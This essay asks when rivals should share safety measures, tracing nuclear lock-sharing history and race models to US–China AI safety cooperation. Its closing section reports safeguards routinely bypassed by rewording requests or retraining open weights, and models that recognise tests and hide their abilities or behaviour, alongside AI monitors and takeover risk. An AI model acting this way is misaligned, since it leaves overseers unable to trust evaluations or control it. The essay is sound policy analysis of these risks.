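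On this account, the Soviet Union could benefit from the PAL in the 1960s because the early version was simple. Russia could get help with more complex systems in the 1990s, such as the warhead monitoring project TOBOS, because its engineers had been working with Americans since 1988. By the time China and Pakistan were candidates for help, the best PALs were deep inside the warhead, which made them harder to share. American contact with Chinese weapons scientists was recent and easily broken off, and there was almost none with Pakistan's. Both countries therefore got help with detectors, material accounting and training.

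China did receive complex help in its civilian nuclear programme, where its engineers had enough time with American ones. By July 1994 five Chinese specialists had completed long stays at American laboratories to study how to account for nuclear material, and they went on to build China's own national accounting system, a complex measure. Pan describes others who spent months or years with the American nuclear regulator and returned to senior posts.

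But civilian accounting also involves few military secrets, so secrecy may explain the pattern as well as complexity does. The two usually go together, since a complicated lock inside a warhead is also secret. The French case suggests that secrecy alone can make a measure hard to share, because even a simple "no" could give away the results of secret tests.

### Law, politics and weakness

The law alone poorly explains why China and Pakistan received only simple protections. The Atomic Energy Act was in force when American officials publicly described the PAL in 1962 and when American laboratories began their exchange with Russia in the 1990s. The Act restricts design details more than general ideas, so it tends to block the same measures that Ding considers complex. Article I sets Pakistan apart from the other three countries, but it cannot explain why the United States refused China.

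Domestic politics better explains the lack of sharing, at least with China. The Cox report changed the politics between 1998 and 1999, while the PAL became no more complicated. The State Department had already taken warhead safety out of the programme before the scandal, and afterwards Brooks could not get his colleagues to approve a single word. Ding could reply that politics did harm by cutting off contact between scientists. That may well be true, but the lack of contact was partly a result of distrust between the governments, so it is not a wholly separate reason for the lack of sharing.

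The recipient's weakness might also explain the difference, since it had helped the Americans get into Russian sites. Hecker had expected to find turmoil like Russia's in China's nuclear programme but did not. Pakistan fits this explanation less well, because it took a great deal of American money and still kept the Americans out, perhaps because a weak country has more to fear from a powerful one learning where its weapons are.

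Long contact between weapons scientists does not always spread safety practices, because their governments must also want them to discuss safety. Chinese and Russian weapons institutes have worked together since the early 1990s, but the Russian sources that Hecker reviewed suggest that they concentrated on weapons science rather than on security or nuclear material accounting.

### What one donor's record can show

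Studying a single donor is useful because American institutions and much of American law stayed roughly the same while the recipients changed, but the pattern may be peculiar to the United States. Hecker and his colleagues thought in 1994 that Russia might already have helped China with PALs, which would mean that another donor had shared what the United States would not.

Four cases are also too few to separate the explanations. In the 1990s Russia had friendly scientists, a government short of money and strong support in Washington all at once, so it is impossible to tell from this case which mattered most. The comparison is good evidence that rivals can share security measures, and it shows how complexity could get in the way, but not how often complexity is decisive.

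Ding also concludes that the contacts that spread safety practices can leak secrets. Hecker is far more hopeful about such contacts, but his account contains an example. He thinks Chinese visitors and students were less interested in particular American secrets than in how American laboratories worked, including how they trained young scientists and checked computer models against experiments. China rebuilt its weapons academy along similar lines, and Hecker now considers it competitive in most of the techniques for maintaining warheads without testing them. Classification rules could not have protected this knowledge, because it was how good scientists worked. An AI company that sent engineers to a rival for a year to improve the rival's security would have the same difficulty, because the engineers could hardly avoid showing their hosts how a leading laboratory runs its research.

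## 1996 to 2026: Models of when helping a rival lowers the danger

Ding's comparison helps explain which protections the United States managed to share, but it cannot settle whether sharing them made anyone safer, because nobody knows how Soviet or Pakistani commanders would have behaved without the help. Researchers can also approach the question with models, in which they reduce a rivalry to a few choices, give each side some goals, and work out what each side would do.

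### Condemn, strike or assist

In *Managing Nuclear Proliferation*, Feaver and Niou (1996) consider a state that is building nuclear weapons in defiance of international controls. They argue that these controls make a determined state more likely to end up with an unsafe arsenal, because it cannot get critical materials. The United States can then uphold the controls and hope that the state gives up its weapons, attack, or accept that the state will keep its weapons and help make them safer.

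In their model, the right choice depends partly on whether the United States is a "purist", which cares most about stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, or a "pragmatist", which will tolerate some spread if the weapons are safe. It also depends on the other state's size, friendliness and appetite for risk, and on how far its programme has advanced. The programme passes through four phases: before the state has a weapon, after it has one but before it deploys any, during deployment, and after full deployment.

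Some invented numbers show how these factors can favour assistance. Suppose an accident with the new weapons would do the United States 100 units of harm, and its probability is 10 per cent without American help and 4 per cent with it. If condemnation has a probability q of persuading the state to disarm, the expected harm under condemnation is 10(1 − q). Under assistance it is 4 + c, where c is the harm from encouraging other states to build bombs. Before the first weapon exists, q might be 0.5, so the expected harm under condemnation is 5 and assistance is better only if c is below 1. After full deployment, q might be 0.05, so the expected harm under condemnation is 9.5 and assistance is better whenever c is below 5.5. A purist thinks c is large and may refuse in both cases. An attack also becomes less attractive with time, since a state with deployed weapons can retaliate.

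Feaver and Niou model dealings with a small enemy, such as North Korea, as a signalling game, in which neither side knows the other's type and each tries to infer it from the other's actions. Such a game can have several equilibria, or outcomes that neither side can improve on by changing only its own behaviour. North Korea prefers the one in which the United States never attacks, whatever its type, while the United States prefers the one in which North Korea never deploys. An offer of help is awkward because it suggests that the United States is a pragmatist, which makes an attack seem less likely. North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006, and the United States neither attacked it nor helped it with safety.

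In *Proliferation Management in the Third Nuclear Age*, four American officers at Harvard (Frketic, Harrison and colleagues, 1996) proposed offering help only after a state has acquired nuclear weapons and other options have failed, to avoid encouraging proliferation. They wanted to spare new nuclear states America's early mistakes, such as a crash in North Carolina in which the aircraft's bomb went through five of the six steps needed for a nuclear explosion. They also hoped the help would give Washington leverage to reverse these states' weapons programmes later. The rule only partly removes the encouragement, because a government deciding whether to build a bomb can foresee the help it would get afterwards.

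This worry is weaker in AI, where the main rivals have already deployed powerful models and no treaty forbids it. A donor has more reason to worry about how the recipient will behave once it has the help. As a counterpart to the attack option, some strategists have proposed deterring a rival by threatening to sabotage its AI projects.

### Seat belts and faster driving

People who feel better protected sometimes take more risks, a response known as risk compensation. The classic example is American car safety. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been 20 per cent higher without legally required safety devices. *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (Peltzman, 1975) found that other effects, including more dangerous driving, cancelled virtually all of this gain. The regulations seemed to save the lives of some car occupants, but more pedestrians died and there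 were more non-fatal accidents.

Like a pedestrian who wants safer drivers, a donor in an AI rivalry wants the rival's programme to be less dangerous to outsiders. But some safety measures mainly protect the organisation that uses them. For example, good backups help a laboratory recover from its own accident but do nothing for another company that the laboratory's agents have hacked. The 1960s worry that better locks would let the Soviet Union keep more weapons on high alert was also about risk compensation.

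### A worked example

The response can be strong enough to make a useful safety measure backfire. As an illustration, suppose a rival chooses the speed v of its AI programme to maximise

10v − 10rv − 5v²

The first term is the benefit of speed. The second is the harm the rival expects from its own accidents, where r is the danger per unit of speed. The third is the money and staff required, which rise faster than speed does. Going slightly faster adds 10 − 10r − 10v per unit of speed to the rival's payoff, so the rival chooses the speed at which this is zero, v = 1 − r. Total danger is r multiplied by the speed, or r(1 − r).

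| Danger per unit of speed (r) | Speed the rival chooses (v) | Total danger | Rival's net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 1.80 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 3.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 4.05 |

If a measure halves r from 0.8 to 0.4, the rival triples its speed and total danger rises by half. Cutting r to 0.2 returns danger to its original level, and only a larger cut reduces it further. Danger peaks at r = 0.5, so any cut reduces danger if r starts below that level. If r starts above it, danger falls only when the cut brings r below 1 minus its original value.

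The rival's net benefit rises with every cut, so the rival would gladly accept the measure that raises total danger. Its enthusiasm is therefore no evidence that the help is wise.

The donor may also dislike the rival's speed because a faster rival is a stronger competitor. Suppose the donor loses 10 for each unit of danger and k for each unit of the rival's speed. Cutting r from 0.8 to 0.1 lowers danger by 0.07, which is worth 0.7 to the donor, but it also raises the rival's speed by 0.7, a loss of 0.7k. The help is therefore worthwhile only if k is below 1.

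### How large is the response?

The best reply to the risk-compensation objection is that people do take more risks when they are protected, but often not enough to cancel the benefit. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some offsetting behaviour among drivers, but the engineering benefits appeared to be much larger.

The evidence on seat belt laws is better, because American states adopted them at different times and researchers can compare states with and without them. *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) used data from 1983 to 2019 and found that laws letting police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt reduced deaths among people in vehicles by 5 to 9 per cent. The main results showed no increase in deaths among pedestrians and cyclists. Some alternative calculations did, particularly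 those that gave populous states more weight, so a small increase remains possible.

In Peltzman and Strong's interview, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman calls his study "a primitive piece of work" and says he would ask a student who handed it in today to redo it. He also says his critics accept the basic theory and argue about the size of the response in particular cases.

Cars may be a misleading guide to that size in AI. A driver who wears a seat belt gains little by arriving first, whereas a laboratory that can safely move faster may win customers or a military advantage. But a laboratory cannot always speed up when it wants to. Suppose a shortage of chips limits the rival in the example to a speed of 0.3. Cutting r from 0.8 to 0.4 then raises its speed from 0.2 to only 0.3, instead of 0.6, and total danger falls from 0.16 to 0.12. Safety help may therefore work best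 for a rival that is already going almost as fast as it can.

Risk compensation also requires that the rival was already holding back because of the danger. A rival that ignored accidents completely would choose a speed of 1 whatever r was, so halving r would halve the danger. A rival that counted only half of the harm to itself would choose v = 1 − r/2, and cutting r from 0.8 to 0.4 would reduce the danger from 0.48 to 0.32. Safety help is therefore less likely to backfire with a reckless rival than with a careful one, although the reckless rival is more dangerous to begin with.

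### Races in which both sides respond

The worked example has only one decision-maker, but in a race each developer's choice also depends on what it expects the other to do. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman circulated one of the earliest formal models of an AI race, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2013 and published it in 2016.

Each team in the model has a capability level and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e measures the enmity between teams.

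Suppose two teams both know that the leader is ahead by an amount d. The leader chooses a safety level s, which is the chance of avoiding disaster if it wins, and e measures the enmity between the teams. The follower can win only by choosing a safety level just below s − d, so its expected payoff from winning is roughly s − d. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e)s. It will stay behind as long as s − d is no more than (1 − e)s, so the leader can choose a safety level as high as d/e without losing the race. With a lead of 0.3 and complete enmity (e = 1), the leader chooses 0.3, which means a 70 per cent chance of disaster. If the teams are half as hostile (e = 0.5), it chooses 0.6.

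Armstrong and his colleagues found that more teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger, and that the danger also increases when teams know more about their own and one another's capabilities. But their model deals only with information about capability, and no team in it can teach another to be safer.

The model can be extended to cover such teaching. Suppose a shared technique halves the speed that each team gives up for each unit of safety. The same reasoning then gives a safety level of 2d/e, so with the lead of 0.3 and complete enmity, the chance of disaster falls from 70 to 40 per cent. This result is more encouraging than the worked example because the technique reduces the speed lost to caution, whereas the help in the example made speed less dangerous. It assumes that the technique leaves both teams' capability unchanged, which is often doubtful in AI.

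Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager drew a less pessimistic conclusion about information on capability from a later model. In Armstrong's model even a tiny lead guarantees victory, whereas they varied how decisive a small lead is. When states learn one another's capabilities, they may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety drastically to win. Overall, public knowledge of capabilities is less dangerous than each side knowing only its own, except when small leads are very decisive.

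This suggests that American and Chinese developers could either calm or worsen a race by exchanging test scores, depending on the scores. An American developer would have found the wide gap of November 2026 more reassuring than the narrower one of July. Advice on preventing accidents does not necessarily reveal either side's capability, so the model gives no reason to withhold it.

Safety knowledge plays a larger part in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), which examines when states will deploy a technology before learning how to minimise its risks. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the state that is behind is not very capable, that state does not use the risky technology until it catches up. If the rivals are bitterly hostile and the state that is behind is capable, it may use the technology sooner. The model suggests that safety advice for a moderately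 hostile rival can wait until the rival has nearly caught up. Advice for a bitter enemy may have to come earlier, though the donor's public is likely to be least willing to give it in that case.

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return, which need not be about safety. No court enforces the pact, so each side must prefer keeping it to breaking it. For example, suppose the discoveries are worth 2 a year to the laggard and breaking the pact would bring a single gain of 15. If the laggard values each year at 90 per cent of the year before, the pact is worth 2 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 20, so the laggard complies. If the figure is 80 per cent, the pact is worth only 10, so the laggard cheats.

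Stafford and Trager find that when technological leadership is very valuable, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. Presumably a laggard close behind would demand too many concessions in return for quitting, while a leader far ahead would see little need to offer any.

### When safety makes racing attractive

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) presents the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma between two states. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches the most competent people at every kind of mental work. Each state gets 3 if neither races to build it and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Only the order of these numbers matters. Each state does better by racing whatever the other does, but both do better if neither races than if both do.

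They reject this picture, partly because racing endangers the winner too. Suppose the risk of losing control of the AI lowers the payoff of any state that races by 1.5. Racing alone is then worth 2.5, less than the 3 from mutual restraint, so neither state has a reason to start. If the states now share a safety method that reduces the loss to 0.5, racing alone is worth 3.5 and both race again. Each ends up with 1.5, half of what restraint had given it. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how sharing safety methods could start a race that fear had prevented. If the states were already racing, the same method would have raised each one's payoff from 0.5 to 1.5.

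Safety methods also don't address some dangers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five catastrophic risks from AI, and a technique that makes a system obey its operators mainly addresses one, a takeover by AI with goals of its own. It would not prevent the other four: a state using an obedient AGI to dominate others, a frightened rival starting a war to stop that, rapid change overwhelming institutions, and people gradually handing over too much power to AI. Faster development could make several of these risks worse.

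### Transparency against security

A donor could try to prevent risk compensation by attaching a condition, such as a limit on the size of the recipient's training runs, but it would then need to check compliance. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain why rivals often fail to agree on such checks. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it threatens the state's security. Coe and Vaynman find evidence of this trade-off in Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War, the great powers' competition between the world wars, and the Cold War.

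Suppose a donor must inspect at least 60 per cent of a rival's data centres to be confident of catching a violation, while the rival believes that opening more than 40 per cent would expose it to sabotage. No level of inspection satisfies both. If a device that showed inspectors only a yes-or-no result made the rival willing to open 70 per cent, any level from 60 to 70 per cent would satisfy both. American and Russian engineers built information barriers for plutonium to try to create this kind of overlap.

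When a donor helps without conditions, as with the public description of the permissive action link (PAL) in 1962, the recipient does not have to accept inspections. A donor therefore has to choose between unconditional help, which it cannot stop from backfiring, and conditional help, whose terms the recipient may find too intrusive, as Russia did at its most secret sites.

### What a donor would have to measure

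To apply the worked example, a donor would need to know how dangerous the rival's programme is per unit of speed, how much the proposed measure would reduce that danger, and how much the rival would then speed up. Halving r from 0.8 raises total danger, but halving it from 0.4 lowers it, so a donor that could not tell these two rivals apart would not know whether its help was making things worse.

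Researchers needed decades of data on road deaths from dozens of states to estimate the effect of seat belt laws. AI has few leading developers, and the catastrophe that donors most want to prevent has not happened. To judge whether their help worked, donors would have to rely on indirect measures, such as how often a rival's agents break their instructions in tests or how many minor incidents the rival reports. A rival that became better at reporting incidents could look more dangerous while becoming safer.

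The race models also require estimates of the gap between the rivals, how hostile they are, and how much a small lead matters. Test scores give some idea of the gap, but Rendall and colleagues expect different parties to reach different conclusions about how AI affects the balance of power. If each side believes it is slightly behind, both may cut safety even though neither needs to. Hostility and the value of a lead are even harder to measure, because they depend on what leaders think would happen if they lost.

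The rival's response may be the easiest quantity to observe, at least after the fact. A donor could start with a modest form of help and watch whether the recipient shortens its testing, releases models earlier or starts larger training runs. Release dates are public, but a laboratory may speed up for other reasons, such as a delivery of new chips. Testing times and training runs are usually private, so the donor would need the recipient's cooperation to track them.

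## 2018 to 2026: Which AI safety measures could be shared, and how

The race models represent a safety measure as a number that reduces the danger. A real donor has to choose specific measures to share, and the first AI proposals did not specify any.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI planned to settle the details case by case, but described a typical trigger as a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

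The condition about values in OpenAI's pledge would have ruled out many of the rivals most in need of help. Kennedy's officials described the PAL to the Soviet Union because they doubted Soviet control over nuclear weapons, whereas OpenAI offered to help a project that was already careful. The pledge also went well beyond advice, because a company that gives up its own work to assist a competitor will probably end up working inside the competitor's programme.

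*Our principles* (Altman, 2026) did not repeat the pledge. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote instead that he expected periods when the company would need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, took the omission to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. The new wording is vaguer but closer to describing help between rivals, because it does not require the other developer to share OpenAI's values or OpenAI to stop competing.

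### A permissive action link for AI

In 2020 Jason Matheny, a member of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), called for a "permissive action link for AI". Congress had created the commission to advise on AI and defence. Matheny's work there concerned cooperation with American allies, which he discussed that May in an interview on the podcast Eye on AI (2020).

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of NSCAI's 2021 final report, urged the United States to "double down" on features that would stop unauthorised people from using or reprogramming an autonomous weapon, which is close to what a PAL does. While drafting the report, the commission had suggested that the United States might share such methods with Russia and China where appropriate. But it was unsure whether AI had any equivalent of the PAL, meaning a technology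 that would make accidental or unauthorised escalation less likely without making the weapon much more effective.

A PAL only blocks the arming of a bomb and does not make it more destructive. But a model that follows its operator's instructions more reliably is a better product and, in military hands, a better weapon. A PAL also stays inside the warhead, whereas anyone who has a model's weights can retrain the model until it no longer refuses anything.

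Critics also object to comparing AI with nuclear weapons at all. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear record and collects the objections to doing so. Critics argue that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. They add that software is hard to detect, that private companies lead AI development, and that experts disagree about how dangerous AI is. They also argue that nothing has yet happened in AI that would unite governments as the bombing of Hiroshima did.

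Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the two technologies differ, because it can show which policies will not work for AI and why. This is a fair reason to study the PAL, but not to expect an equivalent for AI. The history suggests that a donor should look for a measure that restrains the recipient's system without improving it, and few AI safety measures fully meet that standard.

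Even a measure that restrains a system without improving it can lead to risk compensation. RAND notes that American officials held PALs back from Pakistan partly because they feared Pakistan would then keep its weapons at higher readiness. Similarly, China might give a more controllable AI system a military job it would not have trusted the earlier version to do. If the safer system were still unreliable, it could start a crisis that the earlier version would not have been in a position to start.

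### Four risks in four areas

Bucknall and colleagues took a more practical approach and asked what could go wrong if rivals worked together on different kinds of AI safety research. They considered four risks. The work might advance AI capabilities everywhere, strengthen the rival in particular, expose secrets, or give the rival an opening to do harm. They then applied these to four areas. Verification means methods for checking claims about an AI system or the computers that run it. Protocols are written procedures and best practices. Infrastructure covers shared computers and software, and evaluations are tests of what models can do. Their reasoning comes to roughly this:

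| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Strengthens the rival | Exposes secrets | Gives an opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Unlikely in most cases | Unlikely if it checks only facts both sides know | Possible: chip designs, data centre security | Possible: a hidden flaw that lets a cheat pass |
| Protocols | Unlikely, as they record existing knowledge | Minimal where knowledge is shared | Little, unless very detailed | No direct access, but states can bend standards to suit themselves |
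| Infrastructure | Possible, though perhaps only slightly | Less likely to go unnoticed, as all parties use it | Depends: high for national systems, low for testing software | High: misuse of computers, tampering |
| Evaluations | Unlikely directly, but a hard test becomes a target | Possible: methods that draw out a model's full ability | Depends: high for hacking, low for biased content | Low for writing tests, higher for running them jointly |

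They judge verification and protocols to be the less challenging areas. Protocols are the clearer case, because people who write down what both sides already know have little to leak. Verification does well on the first two risks, because a method for proving how much compute a training run used does not show anyone how to train a better model. On the other two risks, it looks no safer than evaluations, and perhaps less safe. The ranking therefore depends on treating a gain in AI capability as worse than a leaked detail about a data centre, or on believing that engineers can prevent the leak.

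Sharing evaluation methods can strengthen a rival's models. To find out whether a model is dangerous, testers have to get its best performance out of it, and any technique that does this also makes the model more useful. Researchers found, for example, that telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers on many tasks. This instruction helps testers find the upper limit of a model's ability, and developers have since built it into some products. It would have been as easy to explain to a rival as the first PAL, but it would have immediately improved the rival's models.

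The ranking is expert judgement. The paper argues from examples and does not measure how much any past collaboration leaked. It also leaves the benefits of cooperation to future research, so cooperation in an area it rates as low-risk might bring little benefit. None of its 22 authors lists a Chinese institution as an employer. Chinese experts might rank verification lower, since their country would have to admit foreign inspectors or install foreign devices, and they might worry less about AI capability spreading from a country that is ahead.

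RAND, by contrast, recommends avoiding technical matters and discussing risk management. The two countries could compare their frameworks for managing AI risk, or the level of dangerous behaviour at which each thinks a developer should stop. They could also discuss "if-then" commitments, in which a developer promises in advance to take a certain precaution if a model gains a certain ability. Officials could exchange lessons from setting up a government safety institute.

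Both approaches favour protocols, but they differ on verification, which is highly technical. Bucknall and colleagues have the better criterion, because a subject can be technical without making anyone's AI more capable. However, RAND's rule is easier for officials to follow in a meeting, and those who are not engineers may not notice when a conversation moves from testing to training.

### Three measures

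Measures within a single area carry very different risks, so a donor has to judge each one separately. For example, it could reach very different conclusions about a public refusal test, a filter for biological misuse and training from human feedback.

A refusal test is a list of harmful requests with a rule for scoring the model's replies. The score is the percentage of requests the model refuses. A good test also includes harmless requests that sound alarming, such as how vaccine makers weaken a virus, because otherwise a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

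A published test made up of requests that a model should refuse is among the safest kinds of help a developer can give a rival. The test can only make a model better at refusing, and it contains no secrets. The recipient runs it on its own computers, so neither side gains access to the other's systems. The donor has to leave out requests that would themselves teach someone how to cause harm.

But a public test is easy to beat, because a developer can train its model on the questions, deliberately or by accident. Suppose the donor publishes 500 requests and keeps 500 similar ones private. If a model refuses 98 per cent of the published requests but only 80 per cent of the private ones, it has learned the published list, and 80 per cent is the better estimate of how it will behave. The test also only reveals a problem, and a laboratory that scores badly still has to know how to fix its model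 and want to do so.

There are two kinds of filter for biological misuse. One sits around a finished model and blocks dangerous questions and answers. It suits a company that runs its model on its own servers, but it is of little use for a model with open weights, because anyone who downloads the weights can run them without the filter. The other removes documents about making biological weapons from the data before training. This is currently the hardest safeguard to remove from an open model, because the model never learned the material.

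A filter of this second kind makes mistakes, and even a small error rate affects many documents. Suppose that 10,000 documents in a collection of one billion are dangerous. A filter that catches 95 per cent of them misses 500. If it also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless documents, it removes about 10 million of them, many presumably about ordinary biology. The recipient's model then knows a little less about medicine, which gives the recipient a reason to refuse the filter. The donor, however, need not worry that the filter will make the rival's model more capable.

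Somebody could misuse the donor's filter to find dangerous documents. In this example, about 1 in 1,000 flagged documents is dangerous, compared with 1 in 100,000 in the whole collection, so a malicious user who kept the flagged documents would have far fewer to search. A detailed list of what the filter looks for could be even more revealing, because it would show what the donor's experts consider most useful to a weapon maker. A donor could share the general method, the broad categories and the test results, and let the recipient's own biologists fill in the details. China has biologists who can do this, so the donor would lose little by withholding the list.

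Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the least suitable of the three. People compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which one they will prefer. In a common version, the reward model gives each answer a score, and the predicted chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is

1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores 2 points more than B, the predicted chance is 88 per cent. The developer then trains the main model to produce answers with high scores.

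Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model to give answers that human raters prefer. Raters dislike harmful answers, which makes the model safer, but they also prefer clear, correct and complete ones, which makes it more useful. Bucknall and colleagues give it as an example of a safety technique that improves performance as a side effect. Researchers published the basic method years ago, so a donor would add nothing by explaining it. A leading laboratory could still offer tacit knowledge, such as how to instruct the raters and how to stop the model from exploiting errors in the reward model, but this would probably improve the rival's products more than it improved safety.

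Sheehan's standard allows a small gain in a rival's capability in return for a large gain in safety. The refusal test and the filter easily meet it, but detailed advice on human feedback might well fail.

### Forms of help that already exist

Publication is the oldest form of this assistance and still the most common. In its charter, OpenAI expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing in general but to make sharing research on safety, policy and standards more important. American and Chinese researchers already write a good deal together. In 2017, China overtook Britain as the largest source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers, though most of those papers have no foreign co-author.

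Open-source tools save the recipient from building what a paper describes. The British government's AI Safety Institute released Inspect, software for running tests on models, and a Singaporean foundation released a similar package called Project Moonshot (unrelated to the Chinese company Moonshot AI). An international network of safety institutes used both in a trial of joint testing. A Chinese laboratory can download such software without asking anyone and check the code for back doors. The software contains no dangerous questions unless somebody adds them, so a donor can share it without sharing its most sensitive tests.

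Rival developers could also share a benchmark, or standard test, for the supervision of AI agents. Many companies use a monitor, often another AI model, to watch what an agent does and stop it if necessary. The benchmark could measure how many harmful actions a monitor misses and how often it raises a false alarm. Bucknall and colleagues think that working together on such a benchmark avoids most of the risks of testing the models themselves, since it scores only the monitor.

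Safety standards are further along than relations between the two countries might suggest. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, leading developers promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. The same year, 17 companies in China signed voluntary safety commitments drafted by a think tank under the industry ministry. The two sets of commitments could be a starting point for a common definition of an "AI incident". Without one, neither country could make much use of the other's reports.

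Countries can also use standards to gain an advantage in trade. Under World Trade Organization rules, countries are supposed to use international standards in place of domestic ones, to prevent favouritism. Chinese firms have had a large part in writing some of the telecommunications standards of the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, and China can then require foreign companies to follow them. Bucknall and colleagues regard this as an exception and think the most influential standards bodies still work well. To the Chinese government, a safety standard that only American companies could afford to meet would look like a similar use of standards to favour domestic firms.

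Through dialogue, experts can find out which subjects both sides are willing to discuss. Western and Chinese scientists have met several times in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, and at a meeting in Venice they identified verification as a promising subject. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that experts in the two countries already agree in general terms about the harmful uses of AI and reasonable countermeasures. If so, further general discussion will add little, and the experts will have to discuss details, which is harder to do without leaks.

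So far, joint tests have been between allies. The American and British safety institutes tested OpenAI's o1 model together in 2024. An outside tester may need special access to the model and the systems that run it, and neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to give the other's government that access. The two could instead run the same test on their own models and exchange the scores, which fits what Sheehan calls "AI safety in parallel". But each side would have to trust the other's scores.

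A neutral intermediary could reduce that problem by holding the private half of a test, running it on both sides' models and reporting only the scores. Early experiments suggest that a secure testing environment can keep the questions hidden from the developer. The intermediary would need to be competent, and for tests on biology or hacking it would also have to guard material that neither rival wants a third country to have. A test of how often models give false or biased answers would be easier to start with.

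Singapore has already acted as a neutral host. In May 2026 it brought together researchers to agree on priorities for AI safety research. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the result, including employees of Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance as well as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The group concluded that companies and countries could share much of this research with little or no harm to their competitive position, at least outside areas of sensitive intellectual property. It is encouraging that people from rival companies would put their names to this. However, the conclusion is not independent support for Bucknall and colleagues, because Bucknall and at least three of his co-authors contributed and the group relied on their paper for the point. The agreement also does not require anyone to share anything.

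Closer collaboration has a longer record in ordinary AI research than in AI safety. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in Beijing in 1998, and its first director, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI. In 2015 a team at the laboratory introduced deep residual networks, a design that made it practical to train much deeper neural networks. Developers around the world adopted it. Both countries gained from the laboratory, but Microsoft probably could not have confined the benefits to one subject. A joint safety laboratory set up the same way would train people who could later work on other subjects.

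### What Chinese developers need, and what they could give

Many Chinese laboratories seem to lack a habit of thorough testing before release, judging by their patchy record of publishing safety results. They have plenty of capable researchers, and an American donor would not want to relieve their shortage of advanced chips.

Open weights make this gap more serious. Open models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones on common benchmarks, and people have misused them in many cases. A laboratory cannot recall weights or see who is using them once it has released them, so it needs to test beforehand what happens when someone retrains the model to cause harm. It also needs to filter its training data and, if researchers can make the methods work, remove dangerous knowledge in ways that are hard to reverse.

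American developers may not be the best teachers of how to prevent misuse. The leading ones keep the weights of their strongest models private, so they can rely on monitoring customers and closing the accounts of those who misuse a model. A Chinese developer that publishes its weights cannot copy these safeguards. It would gain more from American knowledge of biological threats and testing than from advice on how American companies protect their own services.

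A donor may also be unsure whom to help. RAND observed in January 2025 that China had no official national body like the American AI Safety Institute, but several Chinese institutions did similar work and some of their senior staff had spoken publicly about global risks. A donor could work with one of these institutions and have it pass the help on to the dozens of Chinese developers. This approach would suit standards and test software better than advice on one company's model.

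Chinese concerns are shifting in a way that would make such help easier to use. A column in Jewish World Review reports Concordia AI's finding that Chinese attention has moved from what AI systems can say to what they can do. American and Chinese views of harmful speech differ greatly, so a donor that helped a Chinese laboratory control what its model says might be helping it to censor. The two countries agree more on whether an AI agent should be able to delete a hospital's records. According to the same column, the harder task is to convince Chinese officials that AI safety is not a way of holding China back.

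A two-way exchange would help with that. China has practical experience of compulsory incident reporting, which American officials could study. Its researchers are well placed to find failures that appear in Chinese but not in English. This matters for American models because they have Chinese-speaking users worldwide. Chinese open models are also useful to safety researchers everywhere, who can examine the weights without asking a company for access.

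In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it, seeing it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. According to one of the works that Hatz reviews, the lesson is that rivals will not regard an AI proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. An offer of safety help in return for a permanent limit on Chinese training runs would do this, but a shared refusal test does not.

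### Is any measure good enough to give?

A donor should also ask whether its measures work. By 2026, people could consistently get around the safeguards on models that outscored experts with doctorates on some biology and chemistry tests. Training with human feedback and similar methods makes a model refuse most harmful requests, but a determined user can often reword a request so that the model complies, and someone with the weights can train the model to stop refusing.

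Oversight has become harder too. Some models can tell when they are being tested, and may then hide what they can do or how they would otherwise behave. Developers increasingly use AI systems to supervise other AI systems, and people may struggle to judge how well this works. A donor that cannot be sure its own tests are accurate has to limit what it claims for the help it offers a rival.

The first PALs were also easy to defeat, but American officials still thought the idea was worth sharing. A weak safeguard is better than none if the recipient knows it is weak.

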